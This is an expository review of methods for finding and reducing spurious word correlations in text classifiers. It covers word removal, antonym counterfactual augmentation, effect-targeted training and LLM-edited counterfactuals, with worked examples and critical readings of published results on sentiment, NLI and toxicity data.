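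On film reviews, removing words in the order given by the word classifier worked much better than removing candidate words at random. On Kindle reviews, a word classifier trained on film-review words did better than one trained on Kindle words, as it also had at separating spurious words from genuine ones. Keeping only words from a sentiment dictionary scored about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than using the word classifier.

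Whether removal helps overall depends on how common minority texts are. If a share m of the texts belongs to the minority group, the overall change in accuracy is

m × (gain on the minority) − (1 − m) × (loss on the majority)

On Kindle, removal gains 30 points on minority texts and loses 20 on majority texts, so it improves the overall result only if more than 40 percent of the texts are in the minority group. If 10 percent are, the overall result falls by 15 points. For film reviews, the break-even share is 50 percent. The formula is exact for accuracy but only a rough guide for AUC, which also depends on how texts from different groups rank against each other. Wang and Culotta's combined test set contained more majority than minority texts, so the classifier's score on it gradually fell as they removed words. Removal therefore makes sense for a developer who expects the correlation to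 weaken or reverse, or who cares most about the people whose texts the classifier gets wrong.

The test is also partly circular. Sorting sentences into groups requires a list of spurious words, which came from the same human labels that trained the word classifier. If the annotators had wrongly called "wonderful" spurious, the minority group would have included negative sentences containing "wonderful", and removing the word would have raised accuracy on them. The gains are good evidence that the word classifier can reproduce the annotators' judgement, but not that the annotators knew which correlations would fail on new data.

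The toxicity results are even weaker evidence. Wang and Culotta tested only words that signal toxicity, so the minority group contains only harmless sentences, and a classifier that labels nothing toxic would get all of them right. Removing almost any word associated with toxicity, including a genuine one such as "idiot", would therefore tend to raise accuracy on this group.

### Generating training texts with the opposite label

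In their follow-up, Wang and Culotta used matching to find genuine words rather than spurious ones, then used those words to generate new training texts. For each candidate word, they compared the sentences containing it only with sentences that had the opposite label. If the most similar pair had a similarity above 0.95, they treated the word as genuine. They reasoned that if a sentence containing "boring" has the opposite label from a nearly identical sentence without it, "boring" probably determines the label.

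This rule picked 32 words for film-review sentences, and annotators had independently called 27 of them genuine. For Kindle it picked 23, of which 19 were genuine. Annotators considered only about 40 percent of the candidates genuine, so random picks would have included about 13 genuine words for film reviews and 9 for Kindle. But the rule found only about a third of the genuine words among the film-review candidates and a quarter of those among the Kindle candidates.

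Wang and Culotta then looked up antonyms for each word, keeping only those whose coefficients had the opposite sign. If none qualified, they tried the antonyms of its synonyms. Finally, they copied every training text that contained any of the chosen words, replaced all of those words in the copy with antonyms and reversed its label. The negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" became a positive one in which the book "sounded interesting".

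The copies weaken spurious correlations because they keep the rest of the sentence. Suppose 100 sentences contain "free" and 80 of them are negative. If every sentence gets a reversed copy, "free" appears in 100 negative and 100 positive sentences and no longer predicts the label. If only 30 percent of them contain a word from the list and so get a copy, the negative share falls only from 80 to 66 percent. In the experiment, the coefficient of "free" went from −1.41 to −0.92, and the coefficient of "awesome" went from 0.58 to 1.84.

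Wang and Culotta tested the retrained classifiers on ordinary held-out texts and on edited texts, in which people had made the smallest changes that would reverse the label. Crowd workers had edited the film reviews for an earlier study by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, and Wang and Culotta edited 500 Kindle sentences themselves. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the original texts, then on the edited ones.

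| Added to the original training data | Full film reviews | Film-review sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 60.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Antonym copies, words chosen automatically | 74.2 / 74.4 | 68.5 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Antonym copies, words chosen by people from the candidates | 76.0 / 81.8 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 88.2 / 66.2 |
| Antonym copies, words chosen by people from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
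| Texts edited by people | 81.8 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 76.2 | not available |

On the three datasets, the fully automatic method gained 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points on the edited texts and lost 7.4, 2.6 and 2.2 points on the originals. Wang and Culotta's abstract reports gains of 12 to 25 points, but gains that large on all three datasets came only when people chose the words. Lists of fewer than 300 words, which people chose from the whole vocabulary, gave gains of 24.2, 12.1 and 20.6 points, and most of the benefit came from the first 100 or so words. Choosing 100 words is far less work than editing 1,707 reviews, and on the edited full reviews the longer lists came within about a point of the human edits.

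As with removal, the overall benefit depends on the mix of texts. The automatic method gives a net benefit if the share of texts resembling the edited ones exceeds 36 percent for full film reviews, 32 percent for film-review sentences and 17 percent for Kindle. Wang and Culotta also replaced logistic regression with an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order. On full reviews, the balance of gains and losses was much worse, as the automatic method gained only 3.7 points on the edited texts and lost 12.0 on the originals. On single sentences, the balance was somewhat better, and the share needed for a net benefit fell to 22 percent for film reviews and 15 percent for Kindle.

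Wang and Culotta attribute the losses to the original test texts, where spurious correlations still help. That can't be the whole explanation, because texts edited by people break the same correlations, yet adding them to the training data hardly changed accuracy on the originals. The quality of the copies is a more likely cause. Some antonyms fit badly, as when "terrible dialogue" became "pleasant dialogue". Words missing from the list can also do harm. If the list contains "excellent" but not "marvelous", "excellent and marvelous" becomes "terrible and marvelous", with a negative label. The classifier then learns to associate "marvelous" less strongly with positive reviews.

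The gains came partly from the classifier relying more on genuine words, not only from ignoring spurious ones. In the full film reviews that it newly got right, larger coefficients for genuine words contributed more than smaller coefficients for other words. In the two sets of single sentences, the smaller coefficients contributed more.

### Do edited texts help on new data?

The edited tests favour this method, because people reversing a review's label are likely to change the same kinds of words as the antonym program. A harder test is to apply a classifier to text from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did this for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on two datasets of about 8,300 sentence pairs each. One combined 1,700 SNLI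 pairs with versions people had edited to change the label, and the other contained only unedited SNLI pairs.

On MNLI, which draws on more varied sources, adding the edited pairs to the original 1,700 improved accuracy, but adding ordinary pairs improved it about as much. One possible reason is that an edited pair repeats most of the original wording. The dataset with edits had only about 70 percent as many distinct four-word sequences as the one with ordinary pairs. The edits also made the model worse at handling negation. On test pairs with "and false is not true" added to one sentence, which doesn't change the right answer, the model trained on edits did worse than one trained on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone.

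Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If a picture shows two children eating pizza, an editor can make "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, each edited sentence keeps its number but gets a different label. Numbers then stop predicting the label, as a spurious word would, and the model learns to ignore them.

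They worked this out for a linear model in which genuine and spurious features are equally informative. Let m be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change, with the signal measured by how far apart the labels' average features are, squared. Compared with an ideal model, the squared error is 1/6 without edited texts and

(1 − m) / (2(1 + m))

with them. Editing therefore helps if m is above one half and harms if it is below. (Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but the model as they describe it gives one half.) Real language models are not linear, so the exact threshold matters less than the warning that incomplete edits can be worse than none.

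Their experiments with real edits support the warning. Each time, they trained RoBERTa on 1,400 pairs, half original and half with one kind of edit, and tested it on pairs with other kinds of edits.

| Training pairs | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
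| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind and hurt on the others. Antonym substitution makes only one kind of edit, and Wang and Culotta tested it on texts that probably contained many edits of that kind. Their results may therefore overstate how well the method prepares a classifier for other changes.

Joshi and He also found that edited data helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Stronger models benefited less. Using edited data instead of ordinary data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7 to 60.2 percent but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. The edits also strengthened the known correlation between negation and contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent.

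These results don't rule out the approach. Joshi and He raised accuracy on MNLI by including more kinds of edits in the same amount of data. They cite a theoretical defence by Kaushik and colleagues, who found in 2021 that noise hurt performance more when added to the parts of a text that people had edited than when added elsewhere. That suggests the edits pick out genuine features. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who in 2020 improved results on new data by adding training objectives. *PairCFR* (2024) also changes the training procedure, using contrastive learning on pairs of original and edited texts.

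Newer studies use language models to write the edited texts, and the results depend on the quality of those texts. In *Macro* (2026), which covers multilingual topic classification, one source of generated texts improved accuracy on the original test sets of both datasets, while another lowered it by 0.8 and 2.2 percent. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that generated texts generally improved accuracy on human-edited examples in one of those datasets. Joshi and He's strongest negative results concern natural language inference, where many edits can change a label. Sentiment may be easier, since one evaluative word often decides the label.

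### Giving a word its estimated effect

Deleting a word assumes that it should have no influence at all. Bansal and Sharma (2023) argue in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* that this often throws away useful evidence. Film reviewers sometimes include a score such as "8/10". The score can mislead a classifier when the text is clearly negative, but it is helpful when the text is ambiguous. Bansal and Sharma therefore estimate the effect of a word and train the classifier to give it that much influence. One way is to add a penalty to the usual training loss:

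loss + λ × (1/m) Σⱼ (f(Xʲ, 1) − f(Xʲ, 0) − τⱼ)²

Here f(Xʲ, 1) and f(Xʲ, 0) are the classifier's predictions with and without word j, τⱼ is the word's estimated effect, m is the number of words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If adding a word raises the predicted probability by 0.4 but the word's estimated effect is 0.1, training pushes that increase towards 0.1. Setting τⱼ to zero trains the classifier to ignore the word.

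For their reported results, Bansal and Sharma used generated texts instead, because these made training easier. They added or removed the word in each text and used the estimated effect to choose the new text's label. If the effect is zero, the label stays the same, and the larger the effect, the more likely the label is to change.

They estimated the effects with a neural network rather than by matching. The network predicts the label with and without the word, then corrects the predictions using weighted errors, as in the study of Upworthy headlines. But it learns the weights directly instead of dividing by a propensity score, which makes the estimates more stable when overlap is poor. In a test where the true effect was 0.5 and overlap was 5 percent, the average error with BERT was 0.015, compared with 0.31 for propensity weighting.

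The table gives BERT's accuracy on two datasets, averaged over three runs. In the film reviews, Bansal and Sharma replaced high scores with a marker word and deleted low ones. In the comments, they tested the word "kill" and selected the data so that it tended to appear with other toxic-looking language.

| Training method | All film reviews | Negative reviews with a high score | All comments | Harmless comments with "kill" |
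|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 5.8% | 79.4% | 5.8% |
| Remove the word | 78.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 15.2% |
| Give it the estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% | 79.7% | 10.1% |
| Give it zero effect | 89.3% | 33.3% | 78.9% | 11.6% |

Using the estimated effect didn't reduce overall accuracy, whereas removing the film scores lowered it by 10 points. But the classifier still misclassified 85 percent of the negative reviews with high scores. On the film reviews, a target of zero gave nearly the same overall accuracy as the estimated effect and more than twice the accuracy on these misleading reviews, which weakens the case for estimating the effect at all. On the comments, the estimated effect did slightly better overall, and the two methods were about equal on harmless comments containing "kill".

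The classifier evidently didn't fully meet its training targets. If the film score had no effect on it, it should behave like a classifier that never saw the score, but it was 33 percent accurate on the misleading reviews, compared with 79 percent for the classifier that never saw the score. The method seems to have acted as a mild correction whose strength a developer can adjust.

Even an accurate estimate can be a bad training target. In comments from news sites, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raised the share of toxic labels by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13, while "guys" had almost no effect. They suspect the raters were biased. If so, the estimates correctly describe how raters responded to the words, but a classifier trained to match them would reproduce the raters' prejudice. Bansal and Sharma suggest a target of zero in such cases, but that decision requires a judgement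 about fairness, which can't be derived from the estimates.

Frees and Pollack (2025) extended this work in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, using the penalty instead of generated texts. Their example is "love", which occurs in many film reviews. Reviews containing it were 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but they estimated the word's effect at only 2.9 points. A smaller effect is plausible because, in the reviews they sampled, characters fell in love or the reviewer mentioned the film *Love Actually*, and few reviewers wrote that they loved the film under review.

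The estimate of 2.9 points is much less certain than the range of 2.3 to 3.4 makes it look, because that range reflects only different strengths of the penalty. When Frees and Pollack tested the same training procedure on planted words with known effects of 25 or 50 points, its average errors were between 5 and 13 points. An error of that size could turn a true effect of zero, or of 8 points, into an estimate of 2.9. They also acknowledge that long reviews violate the overlap assumption. On comments from news sites, the same model overestimated planted effects by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. They mainly aimed to measure effects, so the study provides little evidence on whether the penalty makes a classifier more robust.

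Another weakness of their penalty is that it compares a word's effect in each text with the word's average effect. In the earlier example, "joke" had no effect in 60 percent of film reviews and an effect of −1 in the rest, for an average of −0.4. A classifier that got both uses right would receive an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A classifier that gave the word an effect of −0.4 everywhere would receive none, although it would be wrong about both uses. Penalising only the difference between the average effects would avoid this problem.

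### Methods that need no list of words

Other methods try to reduce reliance on spurious features without identifying any words. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, apply necessity and sufficiency to the numbers in BERT's final layer instead of to words. They fine-tune the model while pushing these numbers to be statistically independent of each other. They then retrain only the last step of the classifier, deleting one number at a time to see how much the prediction depends on it. They give extra weight to texts that the model originally misclassified, since many of these probably belong to minority groups.

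Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 57.4 to 70.7 percent for toxic comments and from 67.9 to 75.2 percent for natural language inference, while overall accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points respectively. Simpler methods that only give extra weight to difficult texts came within two points of these worst-group results, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, so the causal part of the method may contribute little. This part also measures how much the model's prediction depends on a feature, not whether the feature affects the true label.

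Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between datasets instead. Developers divide the training data into environments, such as reviews from different websites, and penalise a model if the best classifier for one environment isn't also the best for the others. If "Spielberg" predicts praise strongly on one site and weakly on another, the model should learn to rely on it less. Grunenwald and colleagues tested the method in nine settings with planted spurious correlations, keeping the underlying language model fixed. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was 7 to 58 points higher when they reversed the correlation in the test data, but 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data.

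The method needs environments in which the spurious correlation varies, so Grunenwald and colleagues created their own. They cite an earlier study that found little benefit from using MNLI's existing genres as environments. A matching method, by contrast, can work with a single dataset.

The same trade-off appeared in the experiment with actors' names. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57 to 67 percent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76 to 72 percent. A weaker penalty raised average accuracy across the unaltered, helpful and misleading versions from 73.9 to 74.5 percent, but left the classifier much more sensitive to the names.

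## When is it better to edit the text with a language model?

Matching depends on finding a suitable sentence in the data, but a language model can write one instead. For example, it can change only the name in "A gripping thriller from Spielberg that never lets up", so the two contexts are identical. Unlike antonym substitution, it can also rephrase a clause when no single word will fit.

However, somebody has to label the edited sentence, whereas a matched sentence already has a label from its author or raters. If researchers only run the classifier on the edited sentence, they measure the word's effect on the model's prediction, not on the label.

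### From a proposed pattern to a measured effect

*UNMASK* uses a language model, GPT-4o, to propose patterns instead of starting with a list of candidate words. The researchers showed GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, without labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, they asked for up to five surface patterns that recur in the examples but shouldn't matter for the task. GPT-4o described each pattern and wrote a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

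The researchers then ran the code on every pair and compared the results with the labels. They kept a pattern if it was significantly associated with a label in 70 percent of the data and again in the other 30 percent. In both parts, the odds of the label had to be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. They picked ten of the remaining patterns, favouring those that were strong, common and precise.

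This shows only a correlation in the data. To see whether a model might use it, the researchers looked at pairs that had the pattern but not its usual label. A model that relies on the pattern should predict that label too often on these pairs. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten patterns.

Finally, GPT-4o edited each pattern out of a sample of pairs, with instructions to preserve the relation between the two sentences. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B judged the relation without seeing the intended answer, and if an edit failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated

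Δp = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text)

They concluded that the model used the pattern if the average was below −0.03 and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The table shows four of the ten patterns, with the changes for BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Texts edited | Average change | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
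| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

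Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so they differed only in how they used its correlations. A developer who deleted every spurious word that matching found might therefore remove some that the model already ignored.

The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test for both models, but this is weak evidence that the models ignore it. Its average effect on BERT was almost as large as negation's, and it failed because there were only 27 edited texts. The researchers calculated that a test of that size would detect an effect as large as the one they observed only about a third of the time. There is stronger evidence that RoBERTa ignores the three patterns that only BERT used, since removing them changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points on average.

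### Edits that must keep the label

The method found no spurious correlations in sentiment classification. The researchers selected ten patterns for each of two film-review datasets, mostly lists of evaluative words. Only five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and the average changes in BERT's predictions were 0.3 and 0.7 points. The researchers consider this result correct because evaluative words express sentiment rather than merely accompany it.

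The result follows largely from the instructions. To remove "awful" from a negative review and keep it negative, GPT-4o must rephrase the opinion, perhaps as "a film I regretted watching". A competent classifier still predicts a negative label, which shows that BERT can recognise criticism without "awful", but not that the word had no influence. Deleting it, or replacing it with "long", might have changed the prediction considerably.

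CivilComments, a toxicity dataset, produced the opposite result. All ten patterns passed for both models, and the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Rewriting toxic comments without these insults, while keeping the comments toxic, lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. BERT evidently depends on insults and misses much of the toxicity expressed in other ways. But "idiot" is genuine evidence of toxicity, so a large effect on the model doesn't make a word spurious.

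Editing therefore relies only on GPT-4o's initial judgement of which patterns are irrelevant to the task to tell spurious patterns from genuine ones. That judgement was poor on film reviews, where GPT-4o proposed "excellent" and "terrible" as irrelevant. Matching at least compares the labels of matched texts before classifying a pattern as spurious or genuine.

### What else changes in an edit?

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label and 98 had lost the pattern. Even an edit that meets both conditions can be a poor test of a word. In the example in *UNMASK*, the original sentence denies that Nepalese temples take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o's edit says that the temples "cannot" take the form because the style is "unknown". The code that detects negation looks for "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted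 the negation as gone. GPT-4o's instructions had forbidden replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym.

The same edit also removed "all" twice from the other sentence. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so Δp measures the effect of the whole rewrite. The researchers therefore treat it as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. On CivilComments, they also removed one pattern at a time. Interjections then failed the test for BERT, but the other nine patterns still passed.

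Two matched sentences often differ in more than the tested word. Edited sentences can too, but a researcher can instruct the language model to change only that word and then check by computer that nothing else has changed. With matching, the researcher is limited to the closest match in the data.

### Using the patterns in training

Because the Python code runs on any text, it can also divide the training data into groups with and without each pattern. The researchers retrained the models using these groups and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50 percent on HANS. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4 to 65.0 percent, and on pairs where the shared words were misleading, its accuracy rose from about 5 to 37 percent. RoBERTa started at 74.5 percent and gained 4.1 points.

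On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst of 16 groups from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 percent for RoBERTa. Each group pairs one of eight identities with either toxic or harmless comments. An earlier study that used human identity labels reached 70.1 percent, so the automatically formed groups worked about as well.

A simpler search for single words that correlate with toxicity, followed by the same statistical filter, gave 68.2 percent for BERT. The patterns' advantage over single words also depended on how the researchers retrained the model. When they used a method that discounts whatever a simple model can predict from the patterns alone, groups based on single words reached 69.3 percent and groups based on the new patterns reached 66.0 percent.

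### Teaching a search to imitate an editor

Writing a new text for every test takes time, so in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used a language model to train a matching method. They studied concepts instead of words. For restaurant reviews, the concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise. They wanted to estimate how a classifier's predicted star rating would change if, say, the opinion of the service went from negative to positive.

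Take a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. The method learns an embedding that ranks other texts by how well they could stand in for the same review with good service:

1. the review as edited by ChatGPT, with a friendly waiter and everything else unchanged
2. a different review with good service and the same opinions on the other concepts
3. a wrong edit, such as one that drops the praise for the decor
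4. a review that differs on the other concepts

For each of the six pairs of ranks, training compares the similarity s₊ of the better text with the similarity s₋ of the worse one:

loss = −log [e^(s₊/0.1) / (e^(s₊/0.1) + e^(s₋/0.1))]

If the correct edit has a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong edit 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13, so training raises the similarity of the correct edit and lowers that of the wrong one. After training, the method doesn't need a language model to write text. It searches the real reviews that have the desired opinion of the service and picks the nearest one.

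Gat and colleagues tested this on CEBaB, a benchmark in which people edited restaurant reviews to change one concept. The reference was the change in a classifier's prediction between the original review and the human edit. The table shows each method's error, which is its distance from that reference, averaged over three distance measures and five classifiers. A perfect method would have an error of zero.

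| Source of the altered review | One per review | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching trained on ChatGPT's edits | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on ordinary sentence embeddings | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the desired opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

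Editing was clearly more accurate than matching. The trained matching beat the other matching methods, but with a single match it did little better than an average of ten random reviews. It was much faster than editing, though, taking 0.27 seconds to process 100 reviews, compared with 245 seconds for ChatGPT.

When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the reviews that the method could search, its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The method could identify a good counterfactual, but the roughly 730 real reviews seldom contained one. When the search covered only real reviews, the error was 0.52 whether or not the method had been trained on ChatGPT's edits. The shortage of good matches therefore mattered much more than the quality of the embedding.

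### A benchmark that favours matching

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite ranking. They invented rules for how facts about a person influence each other and had GPT-4o write texts from the resulting facts. In one dataset, a job applicant's gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. The other two datasets contain interviews with nurses and posts on a medical forum. To create a reference counterfactual, they changed one fact, updated the others according to the rules, and had GPT-4o write the text again using the same template and background details.

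Here the edits had an average error of 0.55, and all five matching methods did better, with errors from 0.34 to 0.51. The best matching method also put the effects of two changes in the right order 74 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the edits, which is about as good as guessing.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. In CEBaB, people made small edits, which language models are good at imitating. In the new datasets, changing an applicant's gender can also alter their education, and a language model editing the text has no information about how large that change should be. A matched text comes from the same process as the original, so it reflects such connections automatically.

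Matching's lead probably also comes partly from the encoder used in the best method, which was trained to predict the same label as the classifiers under study. The method's error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder of the same general kind. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for the edits. In Gat and colleagues' experiment, an encoder trained on the label had done no better than random matching. Toker and colleagues didn't test the method that Gat and colleagues had trained on generated edits, so we don't know how it would rank.

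CEBaB is the more relevant benchmark for testing a word, because its human editors changed one thing and left the rest alone. The references in *LIBERTy* suit the broader question of how the text would read if the facts behind it were different.

Both comparisons measured effects on classifiers, so neither tested single words or human labels. CEBaB could support a test with human labels, since five people gave star ratings to each original and edited review. Researchers could check whether the difference in labels between matched reviews predicts the difference in star ratings between an original review and its edited version.

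### "Spielberg", searched and edited

In an invented example, ten sentences mention Spielberg and eight are positive. A researcher first finds a counterfactual match for each sentence. Six of the matches are positive, because the nearest matches for two of the enthusiastic sentences are lukewarm and labeled negative. The researcher then has a language model replace the name with "Kowalski" in all ten sentences, asks readers to label the new sentences, and runs a classifier on the original and edited versions.

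| What the researcher compares | With "Spielberg" | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the sentences and their matches | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Readers' labels before and after editing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Classifier's average probability before and after editing | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The two differences of 0.20 have separate causes. The first comes from poor matches and would shrink with better ones. The last comes from the classifier's reliance on the name. Together with the readers' verdict, it shows that the model has learned a spurious correlation, which is what a developer most needs to know. Matching alone would have wrongly suggested that the name's correlation with the label might be genuine.

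The result of an edit also depends on the replacement. Suppose that a bag-of-words classifier has coefficients of 1 for "Spielberg", −1 for "Seagal" and 0 for "Kowalski", and gives a sentence with "Spielberg" a probability of 73 percent. Changing the name to "Kowalski" lowers this to 50 percent, but changing it to "Seagal" lowers it to 27 percent, because the second edit removes the effect of "Spielberg" and adds that of "Seagal". A researcher therefore has to choose replacements carefully, and trying several neutral names is safer than relying on one.

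For a classifier this simple, the coefficients already show everything the edit would. Measuring predictions on edited text is useful mainly for neural networks, where a word's effect depends on its context.

### Who should label the edited text?

Readers are the best choice for labeling the edited text if readers supplied the original labels. Star ratings are harder, because a reader can judge whether an edited review sounds positive but can't know how many stars its author would have given the film.

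Labelling the edited texts with a language model is cheaper, but it measures the word's effect on that model's labels. If the model rates harmless sentences as more toxic when they contain "gay", the word's correlation with toxicity will look genuine. Random labelling errors can also create an apparent effect. If 6 percent of the new labels in the "Spielberg" example were wrong, the expected share of positive labels would fall from 80 to 76 percent, even though the name makes no difference.

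Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80 percent of a set of sentence pairs chosen because people disagreed about them. Sentiment is probably easier to label, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. A researcher should still have people label a sample. If the purpose is to find out whether an edit changes the label, the researcher should not tell the language model to preserve it.

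### Rare words and cost

Editing helps most with rare words. If only five sentences contain a name, a language model can replace it in all five, several times each, even if the data contain nothing similar. Five sentences are still a small sample of how people use the name, and editing them more times doesn't change that. *UNMASK* needs enough examples to establish a correlation first, so its full procedure is less suited to rare words than editing alone.

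Poor overlap is a problem for editing too. To replace "Angeles" in "a detective in Los Angeles", the language model has to change "Los" as well or produce a sentence that nobody would write. A classifier's prediction for such a sentence may reflect the odd wording more than the missing word.

The edits themselves are cheap. A full run on MNLI cost $9.54, including $7.12 for writing and checking the edits. These edits removed a pattern 1,515 times, counting each pattern an edit removed separately, so each removal cost about half a cent. At that rate, editing all 8,882 sentences that Wang and Culotta matched for film reviews would cost about $42. Having ten people label each new sentence would cost far more, because it would require nearly 89,000 judgements.

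A smaller sample is often enough. If a researcher edits 20 sentences for a word and no label changes, the true rate of label changes is probably below 14 percent, which is low enough to tell "Spielberg" from a word like "wonderful". Matching could first sort the words that have many close matches, so that researchers edit sentences only for the doubtful words. If a fifth of the 366 candidate words for film reviews were doubtful, people would need to label about 1,460 edited sentences, at 20 per word.
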